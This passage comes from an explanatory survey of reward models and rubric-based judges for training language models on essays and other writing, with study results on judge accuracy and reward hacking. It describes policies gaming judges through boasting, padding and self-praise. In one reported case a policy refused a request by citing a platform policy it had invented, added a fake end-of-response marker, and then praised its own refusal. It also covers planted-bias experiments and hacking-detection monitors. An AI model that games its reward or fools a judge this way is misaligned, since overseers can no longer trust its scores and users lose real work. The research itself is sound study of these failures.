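An unusually strong or weak opponent makes nearly all the rewards equal, so the algorithm discards a prompt if the verdicts are too lopsided, meaning that 13 or more agree in a group of 16. A random opponent also improves as the policy does. Jia and colleagues considered using the best text from an earlier round instead, but the policy would soon have written better texts.

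Two models, Writing-Zero and Writing-R1, were trained this way, and each was compared with a version trained using GRPO and a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number. Writing-Zero started from a base model with no instruction training. Writing-R1 started from Writing-SFT, which had already learned to follow instructions and reason. The in-house test has 211 requests, and a separate reward model grades the responses.

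| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model + scalar reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model + pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Writing-SFT | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Writing-SFT + scalar reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-SFT + pairwise judge (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests disagree about which reward is better, but for the base model the in-house test is clearly more credible. The model trained on the scalar reward had the highest WritingBench score in the table even though it had begun to produce gibberish. It also padded its texts with explanations of how well they met the request. These explanations were 22% as long as the average text, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero.

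The case is weaker for the better-trained starting model. People compared 166 pairs of texts and preferred Writing-R1 to Writing-SFT 47 times to 13, with the rest tied. Writing-R1 beat the version trained on the scalar reward only 28 to 18, with 120 ties, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

On a test of cultural and creative writing, the pairwise judge picked the preferred text 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the scalar reward model. (Jia and colleagues had to stop training it early.) So a judge that agrees less with recorded preferences may still be better to train against, perhaps because it is harder to game. But the experiment changed both the scorer and the algorithm, so some of the benefit may come from the random opponent and the plain rewards of 1 and −1 rather than from the judge's principles and critiques.

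### Writing-RL: opponents that get stronger

Lei and colleagues instead took the opponents from outside the group. Four strong models and the untrained policy each wrote a text for every request, and a judge model scored these reference texts and sorted them from worst to best. The policy starts against the lowest-scored text. It gets a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and after a win it moves on to the next reference text for that request.

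How much a model learns depends heavily on the strength of the texts its writing is compared with. In a test with fixed references, a model started at 83.71 on WritingBench. Training against texts by one strong model, Qwen-Plus, raised its score to 86.98. Training against the best available text for each request lowered it to 82.51, because the model won too rarely to learn much. Against its own earlier texts, the model reached 86.80, but it soon won so easily that it stopped improving. Gradually raising the difficulty of the references gave an average of 84.5 on three writing tests, compared with 83.4 for an unordered mix.

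The full method raised that three-test average from 82.2 to 84.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 84.0 to 87.3 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the same models to imitate the reference texts produced almost no gain. Lei and colleagues used different judge models for training and testing. Annotators also preferred the trained models' texts more often than those of the strongest competing models.

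Scoring each text alone raised the WritingBench score by 0.8 points, while pairwise comparison raised it by 3.3. Some of this gap may come from the strong reference text that only the pairwise judge saw. In the medical experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, a reference answer helped a great deal even when the judge scored each answer alone.

Lei and colleagues judge each rollout only once, always placing the policy's text second. They expect judge models to favour the first text, so this order puts the policy at a disadvantage. Using one judgment instead of two halves the cost, and judging for a whole training run cost about $54. But if the judge favours the second text, as the *Writing-Zero* judge did at one stage of its training, this order gives the policy an undeserved advantage.

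Writing-Zero compares essays within a group, so the opponents always improve with the policy, but there is no outside check on whether the winning essay is good. Writing-RL uses reference texts as an outside standard, at least until the policy beats the last one. That standard is limited by the quality of the models that wrote the texts and the judge that sorted them.

### DeepSeek-GRM: learning to write principles and critiques

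The idea of a judge that writes its own principles comes from a DeepSeek paper, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which began by testing whether principles help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was 76.1% accurate without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% with only those principles that had led to correct verdicts. So good principles help, but a model does not reliably produce them when asked.

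Their method, self-principled critique tuning, trains a model to write better ones. The resulting model, DeepSeek-GRM, can score one text or several at once. It works in this order:

1. It reads the request and all the texts.
2. It writes principles suited to that request.
3. It writes a critique of the texts based on those principles.
4. It gives each text a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

The model first learns to imitate sampled critiques, excluding those that led to wrong scores and cases that were too easy. It then trains with reinforcement learning, where the reward is 1 if the text known to be best receives the highest score and −1 otherwise.

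That reward depends only on the verdict. If DeepSeek-GRM picks the right essay on Ana's promise for a silly reason, it gets the same reward as it would for a good one. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem during the imitation stage. When they told the model in advance which text was best, it sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. So a plausible critique doesn't guarantee that the judge based its verdict on the reasons it gave.

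A trainer can get more accurate rewards from a critique model by running it repeatedly and adding up the scores. This works with DeepSeek-GRM because it writes different principles each time. Two essays that both score 7 on one run might total 53 and 57 over eight. A second model, trained to predict which runs reach the correct verdict, can filter out those that look unreliable.

| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion parameters | Average score on judging tests |
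|---|---|
| 1 reading | 67.9 |
| 8 readings | 70.6 |
| 32 readings | 71.0 |
| 32 readings with the filter | 72.8 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 71.3. Removing the principles lowered DeepSeek-GRM's score by 2.4 points in a separate test with one reading, so they seem to help.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow and performs poorly on some tasks. On questions with checkable answers, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8 with a single reading, while a scalar reward model trained on comparable data scored 66.7. They warn that automatically written principles could amplify biases in the training data. They tested DeepSeek-GRM only as a judge, leaving its use in training a policy for later work.

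### Kimi K2: a model that judges itself

Moonshot AI used a related reward to train Kimi K2, a large commercial model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as critic, comparing the answers in pairs and ranking them. It learned the basics of judging from preference data before reinforcement learning began.

The critic uses three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics express the general values Moonshot wants the model to have, and prescriptive rubrics are meant to stop it from gaming the reward. Human annotators wrote the third set for particular kinds of request. A tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean lists clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity among the core values, and a ban on opening with praise among the prescriptive rules. The critic can weigh most of the rubrics against its own judgment, so this method is closer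 to the implicit aggregation of Gunjal and colleagues than to a weighted sum.

Moonshot keeps training K2's critic alongside the policy, using answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics, and expects the improvement to carry over to subjective judgments. This keeps the critic from falling behind the policy and may make it better at spotting plain errors of reasoning. It is much less clear that training on mathematics helps a model judge philosophical questions, such as whether a promise still binds after the person who received it has died. The policy and critic are also the same model, so K2 may favor the same arguments when judging as it does when writing.

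Moonshot's researchers acknowledge in an appendix that their rules may sometimes lead K2 to overstate its certainty. The rules discourage hedging and self-qualification and favour direct answers, so the reward may prefer texts that sound confident even where a question is ambiguous. Overstated certainty would be a serious fault in an essay on Ana's promise, because the honest conclusion may be that the considerations are closely balanced.

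### Which judges agree with readers?

A judge model's score on a general test is weak evidence of how well it judges writing. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, two leading scalar reward models scored 94% and 95% on RewardBench, a standard test that covers chat, reasoning and safety, but only 54% to 57% on two sets of writing preferences, where guessing would score 50%.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to measure this more carefully. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, including poems, stories, speeches and argumentative essays. Twenty models wrote the texts, and a filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better,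 the scores differed by at least 1, and the lengths were not too far apart.

On average, the four scalar reward models agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time, and 14 judge models with no special training agreed 53.9% of the time. A reward model that reasons before it scores reached 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging writing probably requires intermediate reasoning.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The 81.8% is one model's score on the English pairs, and the three reasoning reward models average about 65% across both languages. Two of the three have about 7 billion parameters and come from the same series, yet they scored 81.8% and 56.8% in English, so something other than reasoning must explain much of the difference. Untrained judges that reasoned first did no better than those that didn't. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while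 Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason at length, scored 68.7%.

The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so they were only loosely matched for length. Two of the scalar reward models also have identical reported English scores in seven of the eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error and makes the 52.7% figure less reliable.

Fein, Russo and colleagues got almost the opposite result on reasoning in *LitBench* (EACL 2026). They paired stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts and treated the one with more upvotes as better. To make the comparison fairer, they required a sizeable gap in votes, used only pairs in which the winner had been online for less time, and balanced the set so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. This gave 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs.

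| Kind of judge | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge model | 53.9% average, 68.7% best | 73% best |
| Scalar reward model | 52.7% average | 78% best |
| Trained judge, verdict only | not tested | 78% best |
| Trained judge, reasoning first | about 65% average, 81.8% best | 72% |

The trained judges in *LitBench* got worse when they reasoned before giving a verdict. They had learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which may have taught them to sound like critics without improving their verdicts. The scalar reward models did well in *LitBench*, where they had trained on the same kind of stories and votes, but badly on WritingPreferenceBench, where they had no such training. Training on preferences similar to those being tested therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether a judge reasons. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones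 may do better.

Even the 78% doesn't carry over well. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked people to compare the stories their best reward model ranked first and last. These should be the easiest pairs to tell apart, but people agreed with the reward model only 56.4% of the time. On four of five other sets of writing comparisons, many of them between edited drafts by language models, it scored between 47% and 54%. The reward model had learned what users of one Reddit forum like in stories by people, which helped little in judging stories by models, the only kind a policy in training produces.

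None of this work tests how well models judge philosophical arguments. WritingPreferenceBench comes closest, because it includes argumentative essays and its human annotators considered whether persuasive texts were logical and well supported. But its instructions to the judge models mentioned only creativity, style and emotional resonance.

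## Why can the reward rise while the writing gets no better?

Even the best judge models disagree with readers about many pairs of texts. Training makes high-scoring texts more common regardless of why they scored well, so if a judge consistently favours one kind of text by mistake, the model being trained will write more of it. Random mistakes would slow training down without pushing it in any particular direction.

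### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge model's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is whatever the judge consistently rewards or punishes apart from quality, and noise varies at random from one judgment to the next. Reward hacking, on their definition, happens when average bias rises during training while average true quality stays level or falls. (For an essay, it is already an assumption that true quality is a single number.)

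Noise in a judge's scores mostly cancels out over many groups of rollouts, but bias adds up. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to any essay on Ana's promise that ends by claiming to have met every objection. Essay G has a true quality of 0.70 and doesn't include this claim, so it scores 0.70. Essay H has a true quality of 0.65 but includes the claim, so it scores 0.75. Training therefore makes essays like H more likely and essays like G less likely, which raises the reward while lowering the quality of the writing.

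How far a bias spreads depends on how cheap it is, meaning how easily the policy can produce it compared with a real improvement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for this. Their subject is sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the result holds for any trait of a text. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between the judge's score r and a KL penalty of strength β, the probability of each text becomes

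p = p₀ e^(r/β) / Z

where p₀ is its probability under the starting model and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when, among the starting model's texts, it goes together with higher values of e^(r/β).

Say that 10% of the starting model's essays contain the boast, that 1% contain a really good answer to the strongest objection, and that the judge adds 0.1 for each. If the two features are independent of each other and of everything else that affects the score, their frequencies change like this:

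| Feature | Starting model | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boast (bias) | 10% | 45% | 94% |
| Good answer (quality) | 1% | 7% | 60% |

With β at 0.05, boasting accounts for about 85% of the rise in the average score, even though the judge scores a good answer just as highly. Boasting contributes more because the starting model boasts ten times as often as it gives a good answer. With the weaker penalty, the rate of boasting nears its maximum and good answers begin to catch up, but a real judge has more than one bias that the policy can exploit.

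Shapira and colleagues also show that the direction of the effect can change as the penalty weakens. The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so a few boastful essays with very high scores can make boasting more common even if boastful essays score lower on average.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified kind of policy that scoring errors on texts the starting model almost never writes make almost no difference. But they also prove that training can stall even when the scores have no bias. If a mediocre text is much more likely than an excellent one, the policy may first concentrate on the mediocre text and then take arbitrarily long to leave it.

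They saw something similar when they trained a small model on requests with two constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only texts that met both led it to learn both. In other cases the half rewards worked better. A weighted sum also gives partial credit, so a policy might learn to state the objection to keeping Ana's promise but never learn to answer it.

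### When the judge misapplies the rubric

A rubric-based reward can go wrong in two ways. The judge can credit a criterion that the text does not meet, or the text can meet the criteria and still be worse overall. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed a study to distinguish the two.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. One judge model assigned the rewards. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same texts, but its scores were not used in training. Any gap between the two sets of scores must therefore come from the judging, not the rubrics.

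The weak training judge was GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used in *Rubrics as Rewards*. It agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. Most of its errors gave credit for criteria that the panel rejected. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts were errors of this kind, and 4.4% were errors in the other direction. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel about 92% of the time in both fields.

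Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the exploitation rate. This is the share, weighted by points, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The rates are probably underestimates, because one dissenting panel member was enough to keep a criterion from being counted as false progress. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so using a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

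Training with the weak judge improved the policy at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, but it had lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and stayed near its peak.

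The false credits, 53,447 in all, fell into three groups of similar size. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to Ana's promise.

| Judge's mistake | Share | What it would look like in an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The rubric asks for an objection and an answer, and the essay gives only the objection |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The essay never explains why death might end the duty, but the judge fills in the reason |
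| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | The rubric asks whether one can wrong the dead, and the essay discusses grief |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. A better judge therefore seems to help somewhat, by making the same kinds of mistake less often. All three types would matter a great deal in philosophy, where an essay can mention every relevant consideration without connecting any of them.

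### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalisation gap, a measure that uses only the policy. It compares how the policy writes with the rubric in the prompt to how it writes without the rubric, as it does during training.

1. The policy writes ten texts for each test prompt with the rubric in view.
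2. The trainer calculates how probable the policy finds each text with the rubric in the prompt, and how probable it finds the same text without the rubric.
3. The gap is the average difference per token:

gap = average of (log p without rubric − log p with rubric)

The gap is normally negative. At −0.1, a typical token is about 10% less probable without the rubric than with it. As the gap approaches zero, the policy writes without the rubric much as it would with it, which is roughly the aim of rubric training.

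Within each of the four main runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and then levelled off or fell. The training judge's own score peaked at or just before the end of every run, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

The measure works because the policy is already good at following a rubric it can see. Before any training, it scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when the prompt contained the rubric, about twice its best score without the rubric after training with the weak judge. For the same reason, the gap can't detect a bad rubric. A policy that absorbs one completely will write bad texts despite an excellent gap.

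### When the text meets the rubric and is still worse

To look for this second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the policy trained on medical questions with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

The judges without rubrics also scored several qualities from 1 to 7.

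| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are the likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to errors and other things to avoid. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is much harder to list every way an answer can mislead than to list what a good answer mentions.

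The same is true of arguments, perhaps more so. A rubric for an essay on Ana's promise can require a position, an objection and an answer, but its writer can hardly anticipate that an essay will change the meaning of "harm" between the second paragraph and the sixth, or answer an objection by quietly giving up the position it was defending.

I would not put too much weight on the 78.4%.

The instructions told the judges without rubrics to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. This favours the original model's shorter answers. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall score fell by only 0.24 points. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to things to avoid (22.5%), so the smaller drop fits the explanation. However, the evidence is correlational, and each setup had a single training run.

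A stronger training judge reduced this second failure but did not eliminate it. With GPT-5.4 judging alone and without rubrics, the drop in overall quality shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the policy trained with the stronger judge beat the original model only 37.6% of the time.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows a judge's biases in advance, so it is hard to say when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang and colleagues got around this with CHERRL, a training setup with known biases. One judge gives a normal rubric score. A second judge checks only for a planted feature, and each text that has it gets a bonus of 0.5:

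reward = normal score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The normal score serves as the measure of quality. It has its own biases, but in a small check it differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

The researchers planted four features: particular words or phrases, a warm tone, self-praise and a rigid format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following precise instructions and answering health questions. They defined hacking as starting once the reward had clearly diverged from the normal score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring texts.

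| Planted feature | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Rigid format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Warm tone | Instructions | not reported | never |
| Rigid format | Health | not reported | never |

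An odds ratio above 1 means that successful texts had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps, and a ratio below 1 means they had it less often. Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when its odds ratio was higher, though there are only three cases per task. This pattern makes sense because training that rewards good texts also reinforces the features that tend to accompany them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy never exploited two of the biases because the features involved were too rare in those tasks for it to find by chance. This fits the formula from Shapira and colleagues, in which a trait that the starting model never shows cannot become more common.

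Once the policy had discovered a bias, the rewarded feature spread faster if it was easy to write. When asked, the untrained model could produce the words, the tone and the self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the rigid format only 66% of the time. In most hacked runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus barely affected this. A larger bonus did speed up discovery. For particular words in health answers, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

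Some policies that hacked the reward still improved slightly on HealthBench. The model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. The policies that exploited words and tone reached 44.4 and 43.2, while the one that exploited self-praise fell to 36.1. A trainer who saw only a modest gain on HealthBench might not suspect reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect hacking from training records. It compares texts from different stages of training and has access to the prompts, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. Across the six hacked runs, the best version's estimate of when hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of the slow format run. This version cost about five cents per run. Simpler monitors, which examined a few texts at fixed intervals without comparing them across time, missed the hacking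 in three of the six runs.

All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features are also easy to spot for anyone who knows to look for them, whereas a policy that learned to write plausible but circular arguments would leave no telltale phrase.

### Judges that reason before they score

One possible remedy is to have the judge reason before it scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, having been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then trained further with reinforcement learning. The researchers then used the small judges to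 train three policies on a broad mix of user requests, and graded the results with gpt-oss-120b.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the hacking. A KL penalty did not prevent it at any of the four strengths tested, and neither did giving the judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request.

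With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The researchers had to read the texts to see that this was not the success it appeared to be.

One request was for an essay of at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. A model based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and the text of the policy, which it had made up to forbid exactly this request. gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented policy, found nothing manipulative in the response, and suggested a score of 9. The Llama-based model used the same strategy in all 100 examples the researchers inspected.

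The judge's instructions already included a warning about texts crafted to win high scores. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to target this trick specifically, but it still worked. It also worked on a different judge in a different kind of test, the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. This small policy scored 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policies based on the two other models did not do as well on that test.

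Pairwise judging did not help either. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on the same test. It learned to add invented requirements to the user's request that its own response met and the rival response did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real. Newer judges may well resist these particular tricks, but the experiment shows that a weak policy can learn to fool a stronger judge if it has enough attempts.

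It also exposes a weakness in any experiment that uses one judge to check another. The small reasoning judges had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, so they probably shared its blind spots, and a text that exploited a shared blind spot got high scores from both. Comparing two judges reveals only the biases they do not share. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judges from three companies, which makes shared biases less likely, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out such biases.

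### Accuracy on fixed texts is a poor guide

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of texts, using a scale on which 100 is perfect agreement. These scores predicted almost nothing about what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed texts | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
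| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the standard's reasoning | 85.1 | stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the standard's reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the standard's reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to hacking, and two 4B judges whose agreement differed by less than a point had opposite results. Mahmoud and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 76.3 and 80.2 for agreement with human experts on a fixed set of medical answers. Few people would have guessed from that modest difference that one would lead to runaway exploitation and the other would not.

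A fixed test measures how often a judge is right about texts that already exist, but training depends on how the judge scores texts that the policy writes later, after being trained on that judge's scores. A judge can be right about 95% of ordinary essays and still have one exploitable weakness, and after enough training most of the policy's essays may exploit it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the related point that accuracy measured on texts unlike the policy's own may be misleading.

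Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the standard of quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. It stayed below 0.4 even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory.

Fixed tests of a reward model are more useful when the model won't be used for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores were good predictors of how well a reward model would pick the best of several finished texts. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models. Picking from finished texts puts much less pressure on a judge than training does, because the texts don't change in response to its mistakes.

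### How much of this concerns essays?

Most of these experiments involved no essays. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only on medical and science questions, and Wang and colleagues only on instructions and health. Wang and colleagues did test their policies on WritingBench, where the untrained model scored 4.5. Training without a planted bias lowered the score to 4.4 or 4.1, depending on the task, and the hacked policies scored between 3.3 and 4.0. Liu and colleagues included some essay requests but did not report results for them separately.

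Gaming also occurs in creative writing, even early in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that by step 10, stories contained dialogue that sounded profound but contradicted itself.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) provides the closest evidence on expository prose. It compared sections of academic papers by human experts with versions by GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8. Standard pairwise judges preferred the models' versions 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, and judges using model-written rubrics preferred them every time. The texts were fixed, so these results can't show what training would do. But if the experts' sections really were better, as the researchers assumed, the reward from such a judge would be strongly biased from the start of training towards the kind of prose the model already writes.

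## How do length, hedging and eloquence earn reward?

A language model can easily make an essay longer, more hedged or more eloquent, and each change can raise the reward without improving the argument. These qualities are also hard to filter out, because good essays have them too. Answering an objection adds length, an honest writer admits what the essay has not shown, and clear prose makes an argument easier to check.

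### Length

Most rubrics mainly list things that a text should contain, and each extra paragraph is another chance to include one of them. Suppose each paragraph has a 10% chance of meeting a given criterion by accident. A 5-paragraph essay then meets it 41% of the time, and a 15-paragraph essay 79%. Each extra paragraph is also another chance to make a mistake, but criteria about mistakes often carry little weight.

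Mahmoud and colleagues saw this pattern in their medical experiment, where answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria about what to include, but length had almost no relationship with whether answers met the criteria about what to avoid. The researchers don't claim to have shown that the rubrics caused the growth.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more extreme case. After training on a weighted sum of medical criteria, a small model wrote answers four times as long as before. Its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' separate criteria for making the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying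 the referral in verbose text.

The incentive existed before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much each edit changed the reward.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Rephrase it without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
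| Drop the most important advice | −0.9 |

An answer can therefore leave out its most important advice, mention one extra item, and still score higher. Similarly, an essay on Ana's promise might score higher for mentioning Kant, even if it uses none of his ideas and leaves the main objection unanswered.

Shortening the answers by 42% recovered none of the loss in the physicians' score. A reward that gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a related group recovered about a third of it, with the wording of the criteria unchanged. So the extra length seems to be mostly a symptom of rewarding each criterion separately.

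The same researchers also trained a model on writing prompts. Two judge models, shown the texts without a rubric, preferred this model to the original in at least 98% of comparisons, whereas in medicine both had preferred the original. The writing may have improved, or the two judges may favor the same features as the judge that assigned the rewards.

Some scorers also reward or penalise length itself. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words, and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. An older reward model strongly favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove this preference, favoured short answers instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

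Training doesn't always make texts longer. In the *Autorubric* run, texts became a third shorter even as the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers grew without limit when the researchers removed a length penalty from their reward, but shrank to almost nothing under ordinary GRPO that rewarded only the outcome.

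### Why a penalty within the group sets no limit

An obvious remedy is to penalise long texts. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compare several penalties, many of which measure a rollout's length only against the other rollouts in its group. One common measure is the standardised length:

zᵢ = (ℓᵢ − mean(ℓ)) / std(ℓ)

Here ℓᵢ is the length of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If every rollout doubles in length, the mean and standard deviation double too, so

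(2ℓᵢ − 2 mean(ℓ)) / (2 std(ℓ)) = zᵢ

and the penalty stays exactly the same. Here are the numbers for four essays:

| Essay | Words | Standardised length | Words after doubling | Standardised length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1.60 | 1,800 | 1.60 |
| B | 600 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
| C | 500 | −0.53 | 1,000 | −0.53 |
| D | 400 | −1.07 | 800 | −1.07 |

The same is true of penalties based on a rollout's length divided by the group's mean, or on its position between the shortest and the longest rollout. Li and colleagues use the first of these. They multiply the reward by

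1 / (1 + αℓᵢ / mean(ℓ))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. An essay of average length gets the same factor whether the average is 500 words or 5,000. Li and colleagues chose a relative measure on purpose, because some questions need longer answers than others and a fixed limit ignores this.

A fixed penalty per word also fails to discourage padding that every essay in a group shares. If every essay gains the same 300-word conclusion, every reward falls by the same amount, and GRPO removes the change when it subtracts the group's mean.

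Relative penalties shorten texts by favoring the shorter rollouts in each group, which lowers the average length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on instructions, dialogue and creative writing. A small model trained without a penalty averaged 4,207 tokens per response, compared with 2,824 when trained with Li and colleagues' penalty. But the penalty is no stricter at 5,000 words than at 500, so if a judge's preference for longer texts outweighs it, the penalty does not limit how long the texts can become.

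The texts became shorter, but the model kept only about three quarters of the improvement from training. Weng and colleagues trace part of this loss to small gaps between graded rewards. Suppose an essay's reward is 0.01 above the group's average because it includes an extra paragraph answering an objection. If that paragraph raises its penalty to 0.02 above the average, its advantage turns negative, and training discourages the essay even though the paragraph improved it. When Weng and colleagues applied the penalty to stored groups of rollouts, it reversed the sign of 11.73% of advantages under graded rewards, compared with 0.30% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail.

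### Hedging and vacuous credit

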